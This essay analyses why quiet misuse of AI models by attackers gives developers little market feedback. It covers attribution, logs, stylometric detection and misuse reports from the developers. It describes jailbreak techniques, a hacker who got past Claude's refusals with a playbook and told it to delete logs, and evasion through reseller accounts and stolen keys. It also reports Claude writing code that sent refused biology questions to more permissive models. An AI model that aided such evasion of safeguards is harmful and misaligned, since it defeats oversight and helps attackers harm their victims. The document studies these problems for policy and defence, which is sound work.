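# Why quiet misuse of AI by determined attackers produces little market feedback

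## The argument and the terms it needs

A user posts a screenshot of a popular chatbot giving advice that its maker forbids, and people who see it learn which chatbot it was. In another case, an intruder has a chatbot write the scripts for a break-in, but the organisation that loses its files never learns that a model helped.

Some people argue that the difference between these two cases distorts how AI companies protect their models. The break-in does more damage than the screenshot, but the screenshot embarrasses a company that everyone can name, while no customer or investor knows whom to hold responsible for the break-in. A company that watches its revenue and reputation will therefore work harder to prevent screenshots than break-ins. The economic reasoning is older than AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from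 more than 30 countries and international bodies, cites work on pollution and tobacco to show that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source".

### Safeguards and the people who get past them

In this report, a developer is the company that trains a model and either offers it to users or releases its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then download and run). A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using the model for harm, and developers usually combine several. They train the model to refuse certain requests. They run separate programs, called classifiers, that scan users' messages and the model's replies and block text that looks dangerous. They also monitor accounts, close those that show patterns of abuse, and limit some features to vetted customers. A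 developer that releases weights gives up most of these safeguards, because it cannot filter or monitor a copy running on someone else's machine.

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Some of the techniques that Bengio and colleagues list need little more than patience, such as writing the request in Morse code or in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so a user who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers have found universal jailbreaks for even the most advanced models.

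*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of cases from the public AI Incident Database, reserves the word "misuse" for cases in which the user means harm and the developer does not. Its examples include members of the forum 4chan who cloned celebrities' voices in 2023 to make them say hateful things, criminals who used ChatGPT to write malware, and state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China who used it for phishing. Unlike the forum members, the hackers did not want an audience. Their phishing was quiet misuse, which is deliberate harmful use of a model by someone who keeps it private and does not advertise the model's part in it. A visible failure is a safeguard failure that outsiders can see and connect to a named model, whether or not it does much harm.

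### Market feedback and public feedback

Market feedback is what a developer gains or loses through customers, investors, insurers, business partners or private lawsuits because of how its model behaved.

Customers are the simplest channel, since they can leave. SpaceX, which now owns the chatbot Grok, warned prospective shareholders that Grok's ability to make exploitative images might bring "user or advertiser backlash", Gizmodo reported. Investors can pay less for shares or refuse to buy them. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered things that could hurt shareholders, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Those pages ran to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines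 AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Insurers can raise their prices or exclude AI from policies. Business partners can take their trade elsewhere. Amazon, for example, has a stake in Anthropic's competition and sells rival models through its Bedrock platform (Fortune, 2026). Victims can sue, although Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law fits, partly because responsibility is spread over developers, the firms that build on their models, and users.

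Public feedback is pressure from governments, regulators and prosecutors. A lawsuit by an injured customer is therefore market feedback, while one by a state attorney general is public feedback, even if the complaints are identical. Anthropic's filing lists "regulatory intervention" and "reputational harm" as separate dangers. The Pentagon, one of the filing's risk factors highlighted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), is harder to classify. A defence department acts as a customer when it stops buying a product because it failed, but as a government when it uses its authority to restrict the product.

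This argument is about markets, so it has to separate market feedback from government pressure. AI Frontiers mentions an alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattack requests, that led the US government to intervene. Treating any harm to the company as market feedback would misclassify this episode, because the pressure came from the government.

### The five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

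1. The most serious misuse tends to be private and deliberate.
2. Investigators rarely trace it to a particular model.
3. Markets penalise a developer only for failures that they can connect to it.
4. People connect casual public jailbreaks to a named model at once.
5. Developers set their spending on safeguards largely by the penalties they expect.

Conclusion: spending leans toward visible failures and away from serious ones.

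In premise 2, tracing a harm means establishing that a particular model contributed to it. There are several levels of tracing. Tracing differs from identifying the attacker, because police can arrest a hacker without learning which chatbot the hacker used. The attribution gap is the share of AI-aided harm that nobody ever traces to a model.

The first three premises together imply that serious misuse costs a developer little. The third and fourth are meant to show that a screenshot costs it something, but they show only that a penalty is possible. The fifth links this difference in cost to how the developer budgets. The conclusion concerns the balance of spending rather than the total, so a developer could spend heavily on safeguards and still get the balance wrong.

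The argument also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, that the two kinds of failure call for different defences. If the refusal training that frustrates a teenager hunting for screenshots also frustrates a burglar, then money spent on stopping the teenager also protects against the burglar, and the lean does less damage. The worry is stronger for measures like account monitoring, which can catch a patient attacker over weeks but will never appear in a screenshot.

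### Visibility and severity

Real cases of misuse include both serious and trivial ones, and some of each kind go unnoticed while others are widely seen. It is still easy to assume that misuse was serious because nobody saw it, or trivial because everyone did.

| | Little or no known harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: outsiders can name the model | Researchers get GPT-5 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail (August 2025) | A hacker uses Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies (December 2025 to January 2026) |
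| Quiet: the user keeps the model's part private | Covert influence campaigns that few people shared | An intruder with AI help breaks into more than 600 firewalls (January to February 2026) |

None of the four fits its cell neatly. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) classes the Molotov demonstration as an incident because it treats harmful text as a harm in itself, though it names no victim. The Mexican theft also has an entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), so simply counting entries gives the two equal weight.

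A hacker who used Claude to steal Mexican government data wanted to stay hidden and told Claude to delete logs and command history. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), drawing on a transcript from the Israeli startup Gambit Security, reports that Claude refused, but that the hacker then got past its safeguards by supplying a detailed playbook. The hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* relays that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. This quiet misuse became a visible failure because an outside firm had the conversation.

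Bengio and colleagues report that AI providers investigated influence campaigns and found little evidence that people widely shared the content. The operators did not disclose their tools, and outsiders know of them largely because developers investigated and published their findings.

The firewall case comes from AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, which describes a Russian-speaking intruder, or a very small group, who reached devices in more than 55 countries with the help of at least two commercial AI services. Amazon's security researchers could describe the AI's role in detail because the intruder had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. Amazon did not name the AI providers, but a repost under the same title names DeepSeek and Claude. If the intruder had not left those files exposed, the victims might have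 known only that someone had broken in. The bottom right-hand cell is therefore hard to illustrate, because any case documented well enough to cite is no longer quiet.

The severity of a jailbreak can also be disputed. After a bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable in June 2026, Anthropic described the flaws as minor and said that users could get the same results from competing models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without a jailbreak. Fortune reported that dozens of security executives called the capability normal in an open letter. They were arguing about uplift, which is how much more harm an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. Even if a jailbreak's output looks alarming, its uplift is near zero when anyone can get the same output elsewhere.

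### Quiet, skilled and severe

Expertise, secrecy and enormous damage do not always occur together in the cases, although the argument tends to bring to mind an attacker who combines all three.

AWS rated the firewall intruder's skill as low to medium. The intruder tried to hide the work but did it badly, mostly failed against well-protected targets, and could not debug a failed attack or adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. The intruder still did serious harm, including copying complete databases of login credentials from several organisations.

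Skilled people also commonly jailbreak models openly and without a victim. In June 2026 Mindgard, a British security startup whose founder is a professor of computer science, got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent images. The BBC reported it, and other outlets repeated the story, including The News International in *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which named OpenAI and the model's version number. Amateurs can also use jailbreaks that experts devised. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) describes online communities that regularly circulate working exploits.

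These distinctions change what the premises predict. Careless attackers leave files behind, so if they commit much of the severe misuse, investigators will trace more of it than premise 2 suggests. Making jailbreaks harder would also stop more of them. An expert may leave no trail but may also need the model less, which makes the uplift smaller. The argument is strongest for people who are careful enough to hide and still gain a lot from the model, and how many such people exist is an empirical question.

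### Evidence that would count against each premise

Evidence that most severe misuse is open, boastful or impulsive would weaken premise 1. News stories cannot settle this. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents cases that grab attention because it depends on journalism. A better test would start from records that do not depend on publicity, such as developers' own logs or a random sample of investigated intrusions. Determined attackers may, however, avoid commercial chatbots altogether. Van hamme argues in *Jailbreaking* that they will tend to prefer downloadable models with the refusals already removed. Misuse of those models could be as private and serious as premise 1 describes, but ChatGPT's developer could not reduce it, however much it spent.

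Premise 2 would be false if investigators who looked for a model's involvement could usually name the model, so testing it requires knowing the proportion of such investigations that succeed. The Mexican theft shows that tracing sometimes succeeds, but not how often it fails. Bengio and colleagues say that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute even broad trends in cyberattacks to AI with confidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) addresses the related problem of linking an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) to the person who deployed it. In that situation, the victim may see the harm and the model's provider may hold the logs, with no technical means of linking the harm to the logs.

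The word "only" makes Premise 3 vulnerable, because a penalty that reached a developer for someone else's failure would contradict it. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that such a penalty could follow a serious incident involving "any frontier AI", even one that its own models did not cause. Lawyers try to list every possible risk in these warnings, so a fall in one developer's sales or share price after a rival's accident would be better evidence. Even then, part of the argument would hold, because a penalty that falls on careful and careless developers alike gives none of them much reason to be careful.

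A screenshot from ChatGPT identifies the model's maker, but many people use models inside other firms' products, where, as Hoffmann notes, outsiders generally cannot tell which model is being used. If many public jailbreaks happened in such products, premise 4 would fail for them. We should also check whether anything follows once people have connected a jailbreak to the model's maker. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’* describes a universal jailbreak that still worked on several leading models months after someone published it on Reddit. *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak posted on social media for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on a later one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mindgard's experience is partial evidence that publicity can prompt a response. InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), a Ukrainian account,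 reports that OpenAI at first sent an automatic reply and added safeguards only after Mindgard went to the BBC. Mindgard said that it then got past the new safeguards by changing the prompt slightly.

That leaves premise 5, which heavy spending with no penalty in sight would undermine. Anthropic committed itself in 2025 to safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 under that standard although, as Bengio and colleagues record, its tests had not shown definitively that the model was dangerous enough to require it. Large differences between developers who face the same customers would also be hard to square with the premise. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while no universal jailbreak turned up for Claude Fable 5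 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. (Those figures measure an attacker's costs. They are at best a rough guide to what each developer spent.)

Premise 5 is also hard to test because it concerns the penalties developers expect. A developer may well expect that a future catastrophe would ruin it, since investigators would pursue a large enough attack until somebody named the model. Unless defenders of the argument say beforehand which penalties count and how likely developers think they are, they can explain any pattern of spending after the fact.

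## How a harm is traced to a model, and where the trail ends

An investigator who suspects that an AI model helped with a crime has four things to find out.

1. Did the attacker use AI at all?
2. Which model did the attacker use?
3. Which account sent the requests?
4. Would the harm have happened without the model?

The answers usually get harder to find as the list goes on, although one good piece of evidence can supply several at once.

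Market feedback against a particular developer can't start until somebody publicly names the model. News that "AI" helped with a break-in might at most make customers warier of every developer. Customers don't need to know which account the attacker used to react. That matters mainly to the police and to the developer that wants to lock the attacker out.

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must show that the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's carelessness. Proof that a bomber consulted ChatGPT doesn't establish that, because the bomber might have found the same facts with a search engine or a rival's model. This is the question of uplift again, applied to one crime rather than to attackers in general, and nobody can rerun the crime without the model to check.

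### What investigators have to work with

A developer's logs are the most complete evidence. They can show the model, the account, the request and the reply, and developers do catch some operations by watching them. But logs usually don't record what the user does with the reply afterwards. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes propagandists who asked Google's model Gemini to help write articles and produce other material. Google had not found any of that material in circulation, so it knew which model they had used but had no harm to connect to it. Someone who has been harmed normally has no log to connect the harm to a model.

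Seized phones and laptops can help trace a harm to a model, because a suspect's chat history may be on the same device as their purchase records, notes and messages. The police first need a suspect whose devices they can reach, so this works better for a bombing than for a computer break-in from another continent.

Investigators can't count on attackers making mistakes, but a mistake can expose evidence that would otherwise take a police search or a developer's help to get. The firewall intruder left attack plans on an open server, where Amazon's researchers found them, and another hacker's conversations with Claude reached Gambit Security.

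Without logs, devices or mistakes by the attacker, investigators have only what was left on the victim's systems, which is often the malicious code. That code sometimes contains a model's name, but more often it has at most a recognisable style.

### A zero-day exploit with no model's name on it

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first one that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication (the extra login step, such as a code sent to a phone) on a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The attacker still needed a valid password. Criminal groups were planning to use the exploit on a large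 scale. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it began.

The script had long explanatory notes, detailed help menus and a tidy layout, like a programming textbook. It also had a severity score on the CVSS scale, which the security industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10. The score was made up, since a flaw that nobody has reported has no official rating. Criminals have little reason to annotate their own tools like this, and Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped them find and exploit the flaw.

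The evidence that AI wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that it found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a chatbot to write the script, and the result would have looked much the same. Google's argument that AI helped find the flaw is based on the type of flaw. The programmers had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and Google considers language models good at spotting such errors, while conventional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. It is therefore plausible that AI helped, but human researchers also find logical errors.

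Google wrote that it did not believe the attackers had used Gemini, but it did not explain why or name another model. It holds Gemini's records but not those of OpenAI or Anthropic, so it may have been able to rule out only its own product. If the campaign had gone ahead, thousands of organisations might have suffered from an attack that experts confidently attributed to AI, and no developer would have lost a customer over it.

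### PROMPTSPY

The same report covers a case in which investigators identified the exact version of the model. The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, malware that gives an attacker remote control of an Android phone. Its "GeminiAutomationAgent" module sends a description of the victim's screen to gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small model from Google. The model returns an action and a position on the screen, and the malware simulates a tap or swipe there.

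PROMPTSPY's code shows which model it uses, because it sends requests to the model as it runs and has to contain the address. The criminals behind the zero-day script needed a model only to write it, and the finished script worked without one. Other malware in the report follows the same pattern. Google could name the model used by PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, which call Gemini as they run. It named no model for CANFAIL or LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain filler that Google believes a model wrote to disguise the harmful parts. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no useful purpose.

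A model's name in the code shows which model the malware was built to contact, but only the model developer's logs show what the model actually did. The code may also contain an API key, a password-like string that identifies the account to bill. PROMPTSPY's operators can replace this key remotely, so a key from one infected phone may not lead to the account they are using now.

A court would also ask whether the malware would have worked without Gemini. The module needs some model to navigate a phone, but its designers could perhaps have used another developer's. A victim who sued Google would have to overcome that argument, even though PROMPTSPY provides all the evidence customers need to blame the company.

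### Fingerprints in text and code

Google's analysts inferred from style that some model had helped with the zero-day script. Several research groups have tried to work out from style which model wrote a text or a program.

It is now fairly easy to tell whether AI was involved in writing ordinary prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a single document and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one human author in 9,687.

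They then had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked other models to name the source without a list of candidates. The best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and for 35% of those from the other eight developers. It rarely identified the exact model. On texts from models released in 2026, it did so once in 1,792 attempts, and usually named an older model from the same company instead.

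Some errors would put the blame on the wrong company. The three strongest detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Desai and colleagues connect this to reports that Moonshot had trained its models on Claude's outputs. This practice, called distillation, can pass one model's traits on to another. If an investigator relied on such a detector after a crime involving Kimi K3, Anthropic could be penalized for a model it neither made nor controlled.

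Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognise which model wrote a text, then measured how much accuracy falls when the task is made harder. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) took text from eight models, paraphrased it with software, and then stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to each of five model families and checked which adapted version assigned a given text the highest probability. They trained on the oldest model in each family and tested on later ones.

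*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reported up to 95.4% accuracy in identifying which model wrote a C program. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to the same programming exercises from four model families, with and without comments (notes for human readers). In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 web-server programs from 20 models and ran them through a tool that shortens the names in the code.

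| Study | Candidates | Accuracy in easy conditions | Accuracy in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modarres and colleagues | 8 models, text | 81.4% | 71.9% after a full paraphrase; 55.9% after paraphrase and clean-up |
| Ko and colleagues | 5 families, text | 99.7% | 84.3% on newer versions; 74.3% when the subject area changes too |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 families, code | 98.4% with comments | 92.7% without comments |
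| Tihanyi and colleagues | 20 models, code | 86.0% (88.5% in the paper's abstract) | 83.6% after the tool shortened the names |

These results are far better than the 12.5% accuracy of a random choice among eight models, so much of the fingerprint survives even a thorough rewrite. The results on code are more mixed than the averages suggest. The zero-day script was written in Python, and much of what gave it away was in its explanatory notes. For Python, Guo and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 98.2% with comments to 85.3% without them.

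The larger difficulty is that such a classifier chooses from a fixed list. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assumes one of its 20 models wrote the sample. If an attacker used a model that isn't on the list, the classifier will name the wrong one, and the 86% figure doesn't measure how likely that is. *Code Fingerprints* includes no test on unseen models either.

Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, did run that test, on a collection of about two million code samples with 77 models from 11 families. They scored detectors from 0 to 100 in a way that gives each family equal weight. The best detector scored 32.8 at naming the family. Averaged over all the detectors, the score was 14.9 for models that had appeared in training and 4.6 for new models from the same families, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. Even the question of whether AI had written the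 code at all was hard. When the test included unfamiliar programming languages and kinds of software, every detector that they trained scored below random guessing. (Their aim was to show that the benchmark is difficult, and they used standard detectors rather than trying to build the best possible one.)

Another approach avoids the list by testing a single suspected model. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a batch of code came from a particular model. The test worked well for models such as DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, but it needed about 2,000 samples and access to the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to the code. The zero-day investigators had far fewer samples from one attacker.

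Style can still help an investigator decide which developer to ask first, and a match in that developer's logs would be much stronger evidence. Style alone is too weak to justify a public accusation, particularly against someone who has edited the code or used a recent model.

### Chat records from two explosions

Two attacks in 2025 left investigators with the attackers' own conversations with chatbots, which are better evidence than style. The public learned the chatbot's name in only one case.

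On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Six days later the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The accounts don't establish whether police found the chats on his devices. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that investigators had read a note on his phone but still needed to recover information from the phone, a laptop and a smartwatch. OpenAI was helping them, so it may have supplied the chats. Michigan Public (2025) reports that police said he used "generative AI including ChatGPT", so he may have used other products too.

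No court had to decide what ChatGPT had contributed, because the attacker was dead. The public learned of ChatGPT's role because Sheriff McMahill mentioned it at a press conference, and people immediately began arguing about whether it had made any difference. McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether the chatbot's role should cause concern. The episode had everything that market feedback requires, but OpenAI's reply is also the defence one would expect it to use in a lawsuit.

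The other attack came on 17 May 2025, when Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Federal agents recovered a phone he had set up to film the explosion and searched his home (Los Angeles Times, *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb*, 2025). Prosecutors then charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying ammonium nitrate for the bomb.

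The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, which summarises the sworn statement behind the charge, refers to "records from an AI chat application". According to those records, Bartkus had researched explosives in January, three days before Park came to stay with him. The department did not name the application or the model, or say whether the records came from a device or from the company. iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals* uses the same phrase in describing the criminal complaint. The AI Incident Database lists The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) under this incident, and its title for the incident mentions only an "AI Chatbot".

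The FBI has the records, so it presumably knows which application it was. Prosecutors had no need to name it publicly, because they were trying to show that Park had knowingly helped a bomber, and the brand of chatbot made no difference to that. Premise 2 of the argument, that investigators rarely trace serious misuse to a model, is therefore incomplete. Investigators can trace a harm to a model and still produce no market feedback, because the name stays in a case file.

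Anyone suing the chatbot's developer would also have had difficulty proving causation, because Bartkus and Park may not have needed a chatbot. Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that Bartkus was skilled at assembling explosive devices and had built rockets for years. Park allegedly had an explosives recipe of his own.

### What breaks the trail

Both bombers died at the scene, and the police could identify them and search their belongings. Someone who plans to get away with a crime can make it much harder to trace to a model, often through precautions taken for other reasons.

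When access is resold, the account no longer identifies the person using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a growing trade in services that pool many accounts and pass customers' requests through them, partly to save money and partly to get around bans. One group with ties to China combined accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. The developer still logs the requests, but under an account that many strangers may share. If the police arrest one of those strangers and ask the developer for that person's chats, the developer may find no account in that name. Google suggests that developers look for the network traffic typical of these services, which may help them shut accounts down but doesn't identify who made each request.

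Stolen keys make tracing even harder, because they lead investigators to an innocent party. In March 2026, criminals tampered with LiteLLM, popular software that connects companies' programs to AI models from several developers, and stole passwords and keys. Google warned that the theft could expose many victims' keys for AI services. Anyone who uses such a key appears in the developer's logs as the company it was stolen from.

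When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the only records are on that person's computer. Unless the police seize it, they have to identify the model from the style of its output, and open-weight models are among the hardest to identify with detectors. A user can also retrain the model, which may change its style.

Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Bartkus consulted the chat application almost four months before the bombing. If the developer had deleted conversations after three months, and Bartkus had cleared his own history, the FBI would have had no chat records to cite. Break-ins can go unnoticed for longer than that. Deleting conversations early protects the privacy of ordinary users, so a developer may have good reasons to do it even though it makes tracing harder.

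Finally, an attacker can divide the work. The firewall intruder used at least two commercial AI services, so neither company's logs would have contained the whole operation. One model might be asked to tidy up a script and another to answer a question about network settings, and neither request would necessarily look criminal by itself. Investigators with both sets of logs could identify both models and still not know how to assign blame, since each developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with the other's model alone.

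## What developers see of misuse, and what they disclose

A developer can search its own logs for misuse without needing a warrant, a seized phone or a mistake by the attacker. For many harms, only the developer can tell that a model was involved, and the public learns this only if the developer announces it. The developer therefore often decides whether its customers hear about a failure that could make them leave.

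### Where the leads come from

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes how its investigators work in a short account titled *Threat Intelligence*. Their leads come from automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, partners who share intelligence, and published material. The investigators then review the suspect account's activity and ban the account if they confirm the misuse.

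Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes several ways the company learned of misuse. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible, and investigators followed it up. A tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which had been investigating the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led to an account used to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Another tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its platform. It led Anthropic to someone who was using Claude to write political posts for Kenya in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous.

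A classifier mostly judges the text in front of it, which patient users can exploit. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware and fake login pages, but that its safeguards did less well once the user broke the work into innocent-looking web-development tasks. A person who reads the whole account can connect those tasks if the developer still has the conversations. Some services run under zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store conversations, so an investigator has little to review.

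In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month, working entirely with keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist also mixed the requests in with those of the keys' rightful owners, which made tracing even harder.

Even the person typing can be wrong about which model is answering. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude over ten days and shown them Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. If one of those customers had been planning a crime, the police might have seized a chat history labelled "Kimi" and had no reason to contact Anthropic. (The detectors that mistook Kimi K3's prose for Claude's would, in this case, have been right.)

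Despite these gaps, logs contain evidence of misuse that no victim sees. A man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to invent news stories for livestreams. He used a program called "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". His viewers had little chance of discovering that the stories were false, let alone which model had written them.

### What 832 banned accounts say about skill

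In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample was not random, because they chose it from a larger set of banned accounts and kept only those with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Someone who made one dangerous request and then left might not have qualified.

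They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much damage the user did or could have done. They added the parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing, and they wanted to flag, for example, a user who had working malware but no known victim. They acknowledge that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

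The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues allow that better detection may explain part of the rise, and a made-up example shows that it could produce a rise this large on its own. Suppose that 900 attackers use the model in each half-year and 300 of them are risky. If the developer catches a tenth of all attackers in the first half-year, it bans 30 risky users and 60 others, so 33% of the banned users are risky. If it catches a quarter of the risky ones and still a tenth of the rest in the second, it bans 75 and 60, and the share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

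I don't think anyone can separate the two explanations from the published numbers.

Guru and colleagues give one reason to think that behaviour also changed. Earlier users mostly wanted help with preparation, but more of the later users, including less skilled ones, wanted help inside networks they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues also found that users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill is associated with only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a guide (0.27). Lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network, was a more useful sign. The 54 users who had the model help with it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all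 users.

The highest score, 100, went to GTG-1002, an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. Anthropic had disclosed the campaign in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, and several low-risk users had tried more. It stood out because the attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools and had it carry out much of the attack, whereas most users wanted it to write code.

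This evidence is useful but indirect for premise 1, that the most serious misuse tends to be private and deliberate. It undermines the common assumption that the attackers are experts, and it makes the firewall intruder, who had low-to-medium skill and hundreds of victims, look less like an exception. But the 0.28 comes only from people Anthropic caught, so it leaves out experts who avoided detection. Experts who need little help from a model may also score low on the model's contribution while doing a great deal of damage.

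It is even harder to show that the most dangerous attackers keep their misuse private. Guru and colleagues do remark that the most dangerous users may be neither the "loudest" nor the busiest, but this refers to the type and volume of their techniques, not to whether anyone bragged. The study also has no comparison group of people who post jailbreaks for fun, so it can't show that private misuse is worse than public misuse.

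### A spy, a virologist and a dating app

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Outsiders would have struggled to connect three of its cases to Claude, though the cases otherwise have little in common.

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators stole a drone manufacturer's software, took over the WhatsApp accounts of former Ukrainian officials, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. They had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, to redirect guests' devices to their own servers.

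Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the operation or say how long it lasted, but Microsoft (2026) had been watching the hotel attacks since early May. Microsoft attributed them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, which fits Anthropic's own attribution. Outside investigators could identify the attacker from the attack itself, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that a hotel guest or a ministry could have found Claude's name on an infected machine. The operators had also switched off WhatsApp's read receipts so that the account owners wouldn't notice anyone reading their messages.

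The biological case began with the blocked grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. When Anthropic's investigators looked further, they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

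Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through zero-retention partners. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote most of the code for this change. The activity therefore has no clear end date, and its start date is unknown.

No known harm has come from this case, so there is no victim who could name a model. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they meant any harm. The case therefore fits the definition of quiet misuse only loosely, but it shows that a developer may see something worrying long before any harm occurs. If an outbreak did follow, investigators would have to establish that it was deliberate before they could ask whether a chatbot had been involved. Anthropic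 notes that establishing this would be difficult with a virus that already circulates naturally.

A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with Claude-powered personas, while advertising that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 victims. It doesn't say how long the operation ran in total or what first drew its attention, though it says its general checks for account abuse often catch the reseller networks through which the studio bought access.

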